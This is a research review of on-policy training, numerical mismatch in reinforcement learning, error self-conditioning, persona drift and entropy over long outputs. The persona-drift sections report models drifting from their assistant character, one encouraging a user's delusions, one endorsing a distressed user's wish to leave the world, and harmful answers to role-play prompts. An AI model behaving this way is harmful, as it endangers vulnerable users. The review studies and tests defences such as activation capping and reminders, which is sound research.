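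These results are mostly consistent. When teacher and student are close, all the methods work, so the ones that need less compute are the sensible choice. When they are far apart, fresh student answers can drift into text where the teacher's predictions are a poor guide. The results conflict on the teacher's answers, which did worse than the student's stored ones in Zhao's experiments but did best on the target skills in Xie's. Tuning may explain the difference. Xie's team found that the best learning rates for the teacher's answers were about five times higher than for the student's, and that removing wrong answers added 6.5 to 7 points for supervised training. Zhao's team changed only the source of the answers.

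### Same weights, different probabilities

Even when a model trains on answers it has just written, the training isn't exactly on-policy. Developers typically use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round at each step, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text.

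The standard number format for training, BF16, can't represent anything between 1 and about 1.0078. If one program adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If a second program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. A language model does billions of such sums for each token, so two programs that add in different orders end up with slightly different probabilities.

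The differences are usually tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports log probabilities that differ by nearly 1 for some tokens, so one program gives the token almost three times the probability that the other does. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the most probable token after "The problem states" was "that" in the generating program, while the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

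Let $\mu$ be the distribution in the generating program and $\pi$ the one in the training program. The update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big]$$

instead of an average over texts from $\pi$, so it points in a slightly wrong direction. There is also what Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, call a deployment gap. Training improves $\pi$, but users get text from $\mu$.

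VeXact is a generating program built to test whether such rounding differences matter. Its probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. Its developers trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard generating program. The vLLM run improved until step 280, after which its score on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. Since only the generating program differed, this is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a training run.

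A second experiment with a small model suggests how this happens. In the first ten steps, the generating program's probabilities for 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one the rewards called for, while with VeXact none did. Common corrections, which give less weight to tokens with a large mismatch or discard whole answers, came close to VeXact's results when combined well. Without a reference like VeXact, though, developers have to choose the thresholds for these corrections largely by trial and error.

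Qi and colleagues proposed a simpler fix, which was to switch to FP16. This older format also uses 16 bits per number, but it uses more of them for precision and fewer for range, so its steps just above 1 are eight times finer. In FP16, both orders of the sum above give the same result. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

They tested it on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve in 20–80% of attempts, so a sound training method should eventually get the model to solve nearly all of them. With BF16 and no correction, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before training collapsed. With the best correction, accuracy reached 95% and training did not collapse. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%. The FP16 model scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best BF16 run.

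Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, think this treats a symptom. In their runs, the mismatch grew along with the noise in the updates, and training collapsed after about 300 steps. Rounding alone should produce a mismatch that stays about the same throughout training. A learning rate ten times lower kept the mismatch small. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects.

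They also found an early warning in the length of the answers, which roughly tripled on average within a few steps, about 100 steps into training. They prove that the error in the update is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. Their remedy is to halve the learning rate at regular intervals, starting some time after the surge in length, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

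The two accounts are compatible. The VeXact experiment shows that training can stay stable at an ordinary learning rate when there is no mismatch, so the mismatch is a cause of collapse and not just a sign of it. Zhang's experiments show that update size affects how large the mismatch becomes. Changing the number format did not prevent collapse in those experiments, but FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it, so this contradicts Qi's results less than it might seem.

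### Situations that never arose in training

Training a model on its own output covers only the prefixes that arise from its training prompts and environments. DAgger's guarantee likewise applies only when the learner faces the same task in use as in training, so a kart driver that has learned to recover on one track may still fall off another.

Training often carries over to related tasks. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem and found that it roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. Zhao's students, which trained only on mathematics, also improved at programming. But in Xie's main experiments, on-policy training lowered scores on tasks outside the teachers' specialities by 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for supervised training.

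Rare situations are even harder to cover. Suppose that one conversation in a million takes an unusual turn, such as a user gradually persuading the model that its instructions have changed. A training run with 77,000 prompts drawn from the same kinds of conversation has about a 7% chance of including at least one such case, while ten million conversations with users would include about ten. If the model answers each prompt only once, training can't include the situation at all, because it arises only when a person responds to what the model has written. Developers can simulate such users, but only for the situations they think of.

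## Does a model's own output pull it off course?

The views first disagree about whether errors compound, so that a mistake in one answer makes mistakes in later answers more likely, or whether models recover and give later answers about as good as they would have been without the mistake. The same question arises for character, since a model that starts out as a measured assistant may write quite differently after many pages of conversation.

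### When the history contains errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task whose steps are all easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between -99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (-31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. Because the prompt gives the model the facts and the user gives it the plan, a wrong total means the model made a mistake in carrying out the plan.

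The researchers ran the test on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models nearly always got the first total right. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

The error rate also rose as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. Each error therefore counted against only one turn, so the rise means that the model was making new errors more often.

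The cause could be the length of the history or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with sets in which anywhere from none to all of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect under the same conditions. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. This effect is self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

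The evidence is strong because the histories differed only in their answers. It fits the simulator view, in which mistakes are a sign of a careless author, at least as well as it fits the argument from imitation learning, because a history full of wrong totals isn't especially strange text. The simulator view would also explain why larger models do no better. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare self-conditioning to how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. But the researchers made up the wrong answers, and a model's natural mistakes might have a weaker or stronger effect.

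Self-conditioning doesn't have to end in collapse. Suppose a model makes errors at a rate $a$ after a clean history, and that the rate rises by $k$ times the share $s$ of wrong answers in the history. The share then settles where

$$s=a+ks,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{a}{1-k}$$

With $a=2\%$ and $k=0.5$, the error rate settles at 4%. With $k=0.9$ it rises toward 20%, but so slowly that it reaches only about 8% after 100 turns. It approaches 100% only if $k$ is at least $1-a$, which is 0.98 here. Knowing that self-conditioning exists is therefore not enough to predict how a long run will end.

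### Reasoning and shorter histories

When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh on each turn. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, and they presumably recalculated the total from the user's words. The result gives some support to the view that training on a model's own output closes the gap, but it doesn't show which of the two changes was responsible.

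Prompting a model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models with reasoning in their history still got worse as the share of errors rose, although this test is less clean because the researchers had to generate the flawed reasoning with a program. Asking models to recheck the old total before each new step helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. Rechecking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes in the recheck itself.

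Hiding most of the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it was given, the better it did. But this task needs only the last total and the new word, while a model drafting a contract still needs the definitions on page 1.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add within one turn. None of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than six without reasoning. Among 2025 models that used it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of 80% or more, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

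It's less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read the annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its earlier actions, or it may be unable to come up with a better one, and we can't tell which from the records.

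### Errors that simply stay

An error can also do lasting harm without causing new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write a running count of the records, copy a code, add two numbers, and indicate whether the code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in its history, and Serval scored each part of the answer separately.

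In one experiment, Serval raised the count in the model's latest answer by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the false number and never corrected it, so the chance of returning in the two-state model of recovery was zero. These runs contain no new counting errors by Sinha's measure, since the model kept adding 1, but every later count is wrong by Serval's. When each later message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

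The task partly explains this. The model has to carry a number forward, so trusting the last number is reasonable, and it can check that number only by counting the records again. A person would probably do the same. Serval also cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which found that models did not recover after going wrong in a conversation.

Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its copying and addition got at most slightly worse. But its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. It missed codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it increasingly labelled new codes as repeats. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors of any kind, so self-conditioning can't be the whole cause, although the second half of that comparison included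 only five errors.

Serval then put irrelevant text in front of every message. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and addition hardly changed. One small model on one artificial task doesn't support broad conclusions, but the experiment shows why an overall success rate is a poor guide to causes. The same run can contain an error carried over from the model's own earlier output, a decline that comes with length or the growing number of codes, and a failure caused by text someone else wrote.

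### Measuring a model's character

A model's character can't be checked against a right answer the way a sum can, so in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, hermit and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average when answering as itself and its average over all the roles. Projecting an answer's activations onto the axis gives a number for how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

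When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models became more likely to take on other identities. For example, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it when asked where it came from while playing an economist, but after its activations were pushed, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues then had AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and three different simulated users.

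This is persona drift, but the model's own output may not drive it. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This is consistent with each answer mostly following the latest message, because the movement would then depend on the previous message too. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. When the user later asked ordinary how-to questions, the answers moved back to the assistant's normal range, and in half of the reruns Qwen refused the next harmful request.

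The evidence isn't decisive, because a user's message partly responds to what the model has just written. Intimate answers from the model tend to draw intimate replies. Nobody varied the model's earlier answers independently of the user's messages, so some of the apparent effect of those messages could come from the model's own answers.

Models tend to behave worse the further they drift from the assistant persona. The researchers used a first exchange in one of the 275 roles to set the model's position, then asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since models gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant. In longer case studies, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened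 it, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

### Limiting the activations

Most steering methods add a fixed direction to a model's activations all the time. Lu and colleagues instead act only when the model strays, by a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at some layer of the network, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed, the software replaces $h$ with

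$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. If the limit is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 6, the minimum is -4, so the software adds $4v$ and brings the position up to 10.

The researchers set the limit at the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded answers, roughly the average position of ordinary assistant answers. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts designed to make a model play a harmful character, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

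These figures probably make capping look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the layers and the limit by their results on the same tests. The prompts had succeeded 65–88% of the time without capping, so a 60% cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The tests also don't cover role-play or fiction, where users want the model to leave its usual character and capping is likely to degrade its responses most.

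Evidence that capping stops gradual drift comes only from the case studies. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on, the models gave safer answers. For example, they recognised signs of distress and suggested that the user talk to other people. None of the three models was a leading model or a reasoning model, so it is unclear how well capping would work on those.

### Models talking to each other

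Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with no user taking part. In some debates both sides were copies of the same model, so that model wrote everything except the instructions and the opening statement.

The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of the same model started in roughly the same region for every model, then moved apart until each model ended in its own region. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others. Grok 4.1 kept arguing, and Nemotron mostly agreed, with great intensity.

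The paper's separation scores are not evidence of separate regions. Every model scored above 1, but the formula can't give less than 1, and two identical clouds of answers would score 2. The reruns provide better evidence, because selected debates ended in similar places with three different random seeds, and the models also moved apart when they had no side to defend.

When two different models debated, their final answers were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Some models were influenced more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would have ended with its own copy) to 1 (it ends where its partner usually does), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

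So a model's own output can move it away from where it started, but it tends to end up somewhere fairly predictable instead of accumulating errors without limit. The models' stated opinions on the topics also mostly settled and did not grow steadily more extreme.

Ko and Geiping also describe a more dramatic case from a 2025 Anthropic report. In over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the talk moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols, a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed. If every reply raised the enthusiasm by 5%, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 replies. In that case, a character trait would be compounding rather than errors, but nobody has confirmed the mechanism.

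### Long coding sessions

Lu's models kept their character while coding, but in *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found persona drift in coding sessions across many models. Their main test used a real session in which a person had worked with a Claude coding agent for 1,242 turns. The researchers copied the history at 12 points, added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" to each copy, and collected answers from 23 models. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

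After filler, the models tended to reply that they had no preferences. After real coding work, they were more likely to name a language and praise it. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. In a later test in September 2026, Opus 5 scored 1.2 points lower, and GPT-6's score hardly changed.

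We can learn little from these results about the effect of a model's own output, because all 23 models read the same transcript, which Claude had written. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test drift from each model's own sessions. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the effect seems to come from real coding work in general rather than from a particular sequence of events.

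The drift also did not build up over a session. Across 57 sessions, it was already present after the first tenth of a session and then declined slightly, whereas a gradual pull from the model's own text should have made it increase. Compaction, in which the software replaces older messages with a summary to save space, made no meaningful difference.

The measured size of the effect also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Five judge models scored answers from the 57 sessions and disagreed even on whether the average shift was towards or away from the assistant. Their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale, but they agreed on which models shifted more. Measures such as answer length and the number of hedging phrases also suggest that the manner of the answers really changed in the main session.

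The two coding results don't really conflict. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, which is typical assistant work. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question and examined the wording of the answer. A model can be a good coding assistant and still say that it likes Python. Ding's team also tried steering the model along one internal axis. This did not restore the scores, which suggests that the two studies measured different things.

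Session length is a less likely explanation. Lu's conversations had at most 15 turns, but some of Ding's models shifted almost at once.

### Assigned characters fade, and so does the default

Many applications give a model a character other than its default, such as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and ran each conversation for over 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

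All the characters faded, and faster when the user asked for help. The models' answers grew more like those of the same model without a character, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, the researchers' software found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two. When asked how to cause someone the most pain, Gemma 3 27B in the role of the vampire Lestat answered at the start but refused after 102 rounds. Larger models kept their characters better, but not completely.

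This result and Lu's, in which the model drifts away from its default character, seem to conflict, but both fit the idea that a model moves towards whatever character would usually answer the messages it receives. Requests for recipes and travel plans are usually answered by an assistant, so a model playing a vampire drifts back towards the default when it receives them. If a user confesses to being lonely, the usual respondent is a close friend, and a model that began as an assistant drifts towards that character instead. On this account, the default character is strongly favoured from the start, though the model doesn't always return to it.

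The account is incomplete, because characters also faded in interviews where the questions kept prompting the model to play them. As the history grows, the description at the top becomes a smaller part of it and may influence the model less. The model's own answers could also contribute, if each one is slightly less in character and the model follows it in the next. The user's reactions weren't a cause, because the researchers fixed all the user's messages in advance.

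A model that seems to have drifted may simply no longer be receiving its instructions, so that is worth checking first. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that suddenly treated Paul as somebody else. This happened because the software had sent the description of Paul only at the start of the session and left it out of later calls. The obvious suspect had been a series of automatic status checks that filled the agent's history with repetitive exchanges.

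When Fraile Navarro sent the description of Paul at every turn, the agent failed in none of 46 tests. When the software sent it only once, the agent failed in 37 of 40, and it did no worse after 15 status checks than after one. The conversation history also had some effect. After a conversation rich in Paul's character, the agent stayed Paul in all 20 tests without the description. But the failure could go unnoticed. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered after the user contradicted them, only one still identified as Paul when asked who was talking.

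The 46 clean results are compatible with the fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found. Fraile Navarro tested for gross failures, such as a model denying that it was Paul, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored style and knowledge over 100 rounds. A model may still identify as its persona long after it has stopped writing in that persona's style.

### Do reminders help?

If an instruction has less effect as the text grows, repeating it should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54.

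Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder, none of which stayed in the history after the next reply:

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its character | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The complete description of the character | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
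| New instructions on the behaviours that had faded | 87% | 18.9 |

The targeted instructions were by far the most effective, and the remaining fall from 26.6 to 18.9 happened mostly before the first of them could take effect. But their advantage is partly due to the study's design, because a monitoring model wrote them from the judges' ratings of 18 symptoms, and the same ratings were also used to measure how well they worked. Some of the decline without reminders may also be natural, since a student who has already described a distracted morning may move on to other subjects.

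Sending reminders only when the score had dropped worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. In both fixed-schedule conditions, scores held roughly steady right after a reminder and fell by about 5 points between reminders. The model's in-character reply stayed in the history after the reminder was gone, but it did little to keep the next replies in character. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply copy their own recent output.

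Serval's ledger also shows that repeated corrections work better than a single one. In 200-step runs with irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. It never went wrong when each message also stated the true count, but it went wrong in 19 of 20 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced that statement. Of 15 runs that received a single correction after the first error, only four then stayed correct until the end of the run, at least five steps later. Repeated correction requires somebody to know the true count, and in most real tasks people use a model because nobody knows the answer.

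Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange reminding each model that it is an AI without preferences, and nearly all the models' scores returned to the top of the scale. The test questions ask about preferences, so the reminder contains the expected answer, which makes the recovery less impressive. On requests for a strict output format, the exchange helped no more than a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention character.

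### How to separate the causes

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of errors by changing only the model's earlier answers. Experiments on character also need to change only the model's earlier answers.

A researcher could fix 100 user messages that don't refer to the model's replies, and then give the same model four different histories before the same final question:

| History before the final question | What it contains |
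|---|---|
| The model's answers, written one after another | Length, the user's messages, normal answers and any drift that has built up |
| The model's answers to each message, written separately with no history | The same, without the build-up |
| Another model's answers to the same messages | The same as the separate answers, but by a different author |
| Meaningless filler | Length only |

All four histories would need to have about the same number of tokens. Suppose the final answer scores 10 points lower after the continuous history than after no history, 6 points lower after the separately written answers, and 2 points lower after filler. Length would then explain 2 points of the 10-point drop, the content of an ordinary conversation another 4, and the build-up of the model's own text the remaining 4. If another model's answers also lowered the score by 6 points, which model wrote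 the answers would make no difference by itself.

Fixed messages leave out the user's reactions, which could amplify a small change in the model. Lu's replays suggest a way to include them. They reused messages that a user had written in response to a drifting model. With capping on, the model answered those messages more steadily, and the conversations still made sense. A researcher could keep the steadier answers in the history, switch capping off and let the model write the next reply. If that reply stays close to the assistant, the model's own earlier answers had been pulling it away, but if it drifts at once, the user's messages were enough to cause the drift.

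## Do longer outputs become harder to predict?

A model's next-word predictions can become more or less certain over a hundred pages, even if its character stays the same. They become less certain in base models that sample freely and tend to become more certain in post-trained models. Neither trend is a good guide to reliability, because a model that is nearly certain of every word can still reach different answers on different runs.

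### Base models lose certainty

A model is calibrated in entropy if its entropy on its own text matches its log loss on real text, as a perfect model's would at any length. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was far from calibrated. Its uncertainty on real text was about equal to a choice among 23.7 equally likely words, but this rose to 61.2 words in its own long texts. The three other models they tested also became less certain, though one rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

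Their worst-case theorem covers the average over a whole text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, restate it for a single step. If a model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its log loss by as much as

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

This formula leaves out constants and a factor for the size of the vocabulary. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, it gives about 0.1 at step 10, 1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 100,000. To see what real models do, Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models of 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from four families. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. For each example, the model received 128 tokens of human writing, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens by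 plain random sampling. The researchers averaged over 5,000 examples for each model and kind of text.

Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. Entropy on the models' own continuations was well above log loss, and the gap widened as the text went on.

Larger models had only slightly smaller calibration errors on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues define this error as average entropy on the model's own text minus average log loss on human text, and they fitted it to a power of model size. For articles and stories the exponent was around -0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error about 11% smaller. For programs it was around -0.3, so the same increase in size halves the error.

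### Why size helps so little

Cao and colleagues use a simplified model of rare words to explain why drift does not fall as one might expect in larger models, which predict each word better. They assume that a language model has seen $m$ tokens in training and that the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The language model writes normally if every word in the prefix occurred at least twice in training. Once it writes a word that it saw only once, everything after that has high entropy.

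The chance of writing such a word at any step is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

A thousand times more data reduces this chance to a tenth if $\alpha=1.5$, but only to about half if $\alpha=1.1$. More data makes the old rare words familiar but also adds new words that occur just once, and when $\alpha$ is close to 1 there are nearly as many of these as before. The same may hold for rare facts and ideas, which matter more than rare words for a large model.

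Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ in each kind of text and compared the predicted exponents with the ones they had fitted:

| | Wikipedia articles | Stories | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured $\alpha$ | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.09 | -0.10 | -0.33 |
| Llama 2 and Pythia (older) | about 0 | about 0 | about -0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (newer) | about -0.13 | about -0.13 | about -0.35 |

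The seemingly good match rests on one contrast, between prose and code, which differ in much more than their word frequencies. Cao and colleagues say more datasets are needed. The prediction for Wikipedia is also questionable, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, whose frequencies would add up to infinity with $\alpha$ below 1. The newer model families improved faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because the newer models were trained on cleaner, less varied text at the end of training, but most of the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

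The simplified model also makes every derailment permanent, as LeCun's formula does. Real models recover from some errors. But in these experiments the gap was still growing at around 1,000 tokens, whereas entropy would level off early in the text if models recovered from every error within a few dozen tokens. The measurements are therefore consistent with some odd words doing no lasting harm and others changing the rest of the text.

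### The price of truncation

Few people see this rise in entropy, because most software discards unlikely tokens or lowers the temperature. If the software keeps only "all" and "the" in the four-word example from the opening section, the entropy falls from 1.21 nats to 0.68. But if the model's original probabilities are right, real text continues with "your" or "that" 23% of the time, and the truncated model can never write either word there.

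Cao and colleagues measure this drawback by the log loss on human text, which rises when a model gives too little probability to something people write. Each step in lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 reduced entropy and raised log loss. The temperature at which the two were equal was about the same for small and large models. That would explain why people still truncate large models' output about as much as small models', even though large models write better.

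Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had a similar effect, lowering entropy and raising log loss. In the largest models, entropy ended up below log loss. However, the relation to size differed between model families, which their developers had trained in different ways.

The loss of variety matters when someone needs many different outputs, for example to train another model or compare several attempts at a hard problem. In principle, this loss is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every complete text to a suitable power, then rescaling, calibrates a model without raising its log loss. But rescaling requires summing over all possible texts, which no computer can do.

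Cao and colleagues found a version that takes one token at a time. It changes the probability $p(v)$ of each candidate token $v$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}(v)\;\propto\;p(v)^{1+\alpha_t}\,e^{-\alpha_t H(v)}$$

where $H(v)$ is the total entropy of everything the model would go on to write after $v$, and the weight $\alpha_t$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ for word frequencies) is whatever gives the lowest log loss on real text at that step.

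Truncation removes unlikely tokens, whereas this method lowers the probability of tokens that lead to confused text. For example, the faulty model from the opening section writes pure noise after a garbled symbol. With 1,000 tokens left to generate, noise has about 7,800 nats more entropy than normal text. Even if $\alpha_t$ is only 0.01, the method reduces the symbol's probability by a factor of $e^{78}$, but reduces that of an equally rare, harmless word by at most about 7%.

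The proof assumes that another model can predict $H(v)$ accurately. The procedure as written would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can use it yet. The proof does show that text can be more stable without being less varied.

### Post-trained models gain certainty

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured certainty by the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

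$$B=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\Big)$$

The branching factor is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual choice. An entropy of 1.74 nats corresponds to a branching factor of 5.7, and an entropy of 0.02 nats corresponds to 1.02, which leaves hardly any choice.

Post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value. The reduction was larger at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. No other factor tested, including model size and the amount of information in the prompt, had a larger effect.

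The branching factor also tended to fall as the output grew longer, even in base models and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, but the two teams drew tokens differently. Yang and colleagues kept only the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability at each step and calculated entropy after discarding the rest. This removed the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise.

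An experiment by G. and Lindsey helps to explain why this matters. They gave a model a fixed prefix, added one token, and recorded how much the entropy of the next prediction changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token and $S$ is how surprising the token was, the relative change was roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

with a positive $a$. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain, and an unsurprising one makes it more certain. Under plain random drawing, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero. Truncation makes the tokens less surprising on average. In the four-word example, keeping only the top two words lowers the average surprise from 1.21 to 0.94 nats. A base model that writes with truncation therefore keeps reading text that it finds a little too predictable, and becomes more certain.

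G. and Lindsey confirmed this pattern in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. As the model continued web pages, its entropy fell at low temperatures, stayed about level at temperature 1, and rose at a high temperature. Cao and colleagues, however, found a steady rise at temperature 1 in a set of models that included a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Cao's result deserves more weight. G. and Lindsey used 20 continuations per temperature and Cao's team used 5,000, which makes an average about 16 times more precise if the texts are equally variable. A small sample can easily miss the rise, because it may come from a few derailed texts. If 5% of texts derail, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 will include none of them. The prompts also differed, so the flat curve may be right for web pages, but it isn't strong evidence that large base models have stopped drifting.

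The second term of the equation matters more in a chat. $\beta$ was close to zero for the base model and for the post-trained model reading web text. It was strongly negative for the post-trained model at the start of a chat answer, so the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey measured this only at the start of the answer, so we can't infer from this how certain the model will be 5,000 tokens later.

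### Is it the model's own text that has this effect?

Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the model's own text by replacing the beginning of an output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They conclude that models narrow their choices simply by reading what they have written. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the random tokens were nonsense as well as not written by the model. Text by another competent writer would be a better comparison.

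G. and Lindsey compared five post-trained models from different developers on answers to the same prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. This can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text, because every model would then have had its lowest entropy on that model's answers. They report that entropy was 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text. The difference grew with model size and was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters.

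The base models tested showed no such advantage, so the fall in base models' branching factor probably comes from predictable text in the context, whoever wrote it.

Post-trained models also had higher entropy when they read their own text as a different character from the one they had written it as. Entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the normal assistant. G. and Lindsey suggest that familiarity from training adds to the effect of predictability.

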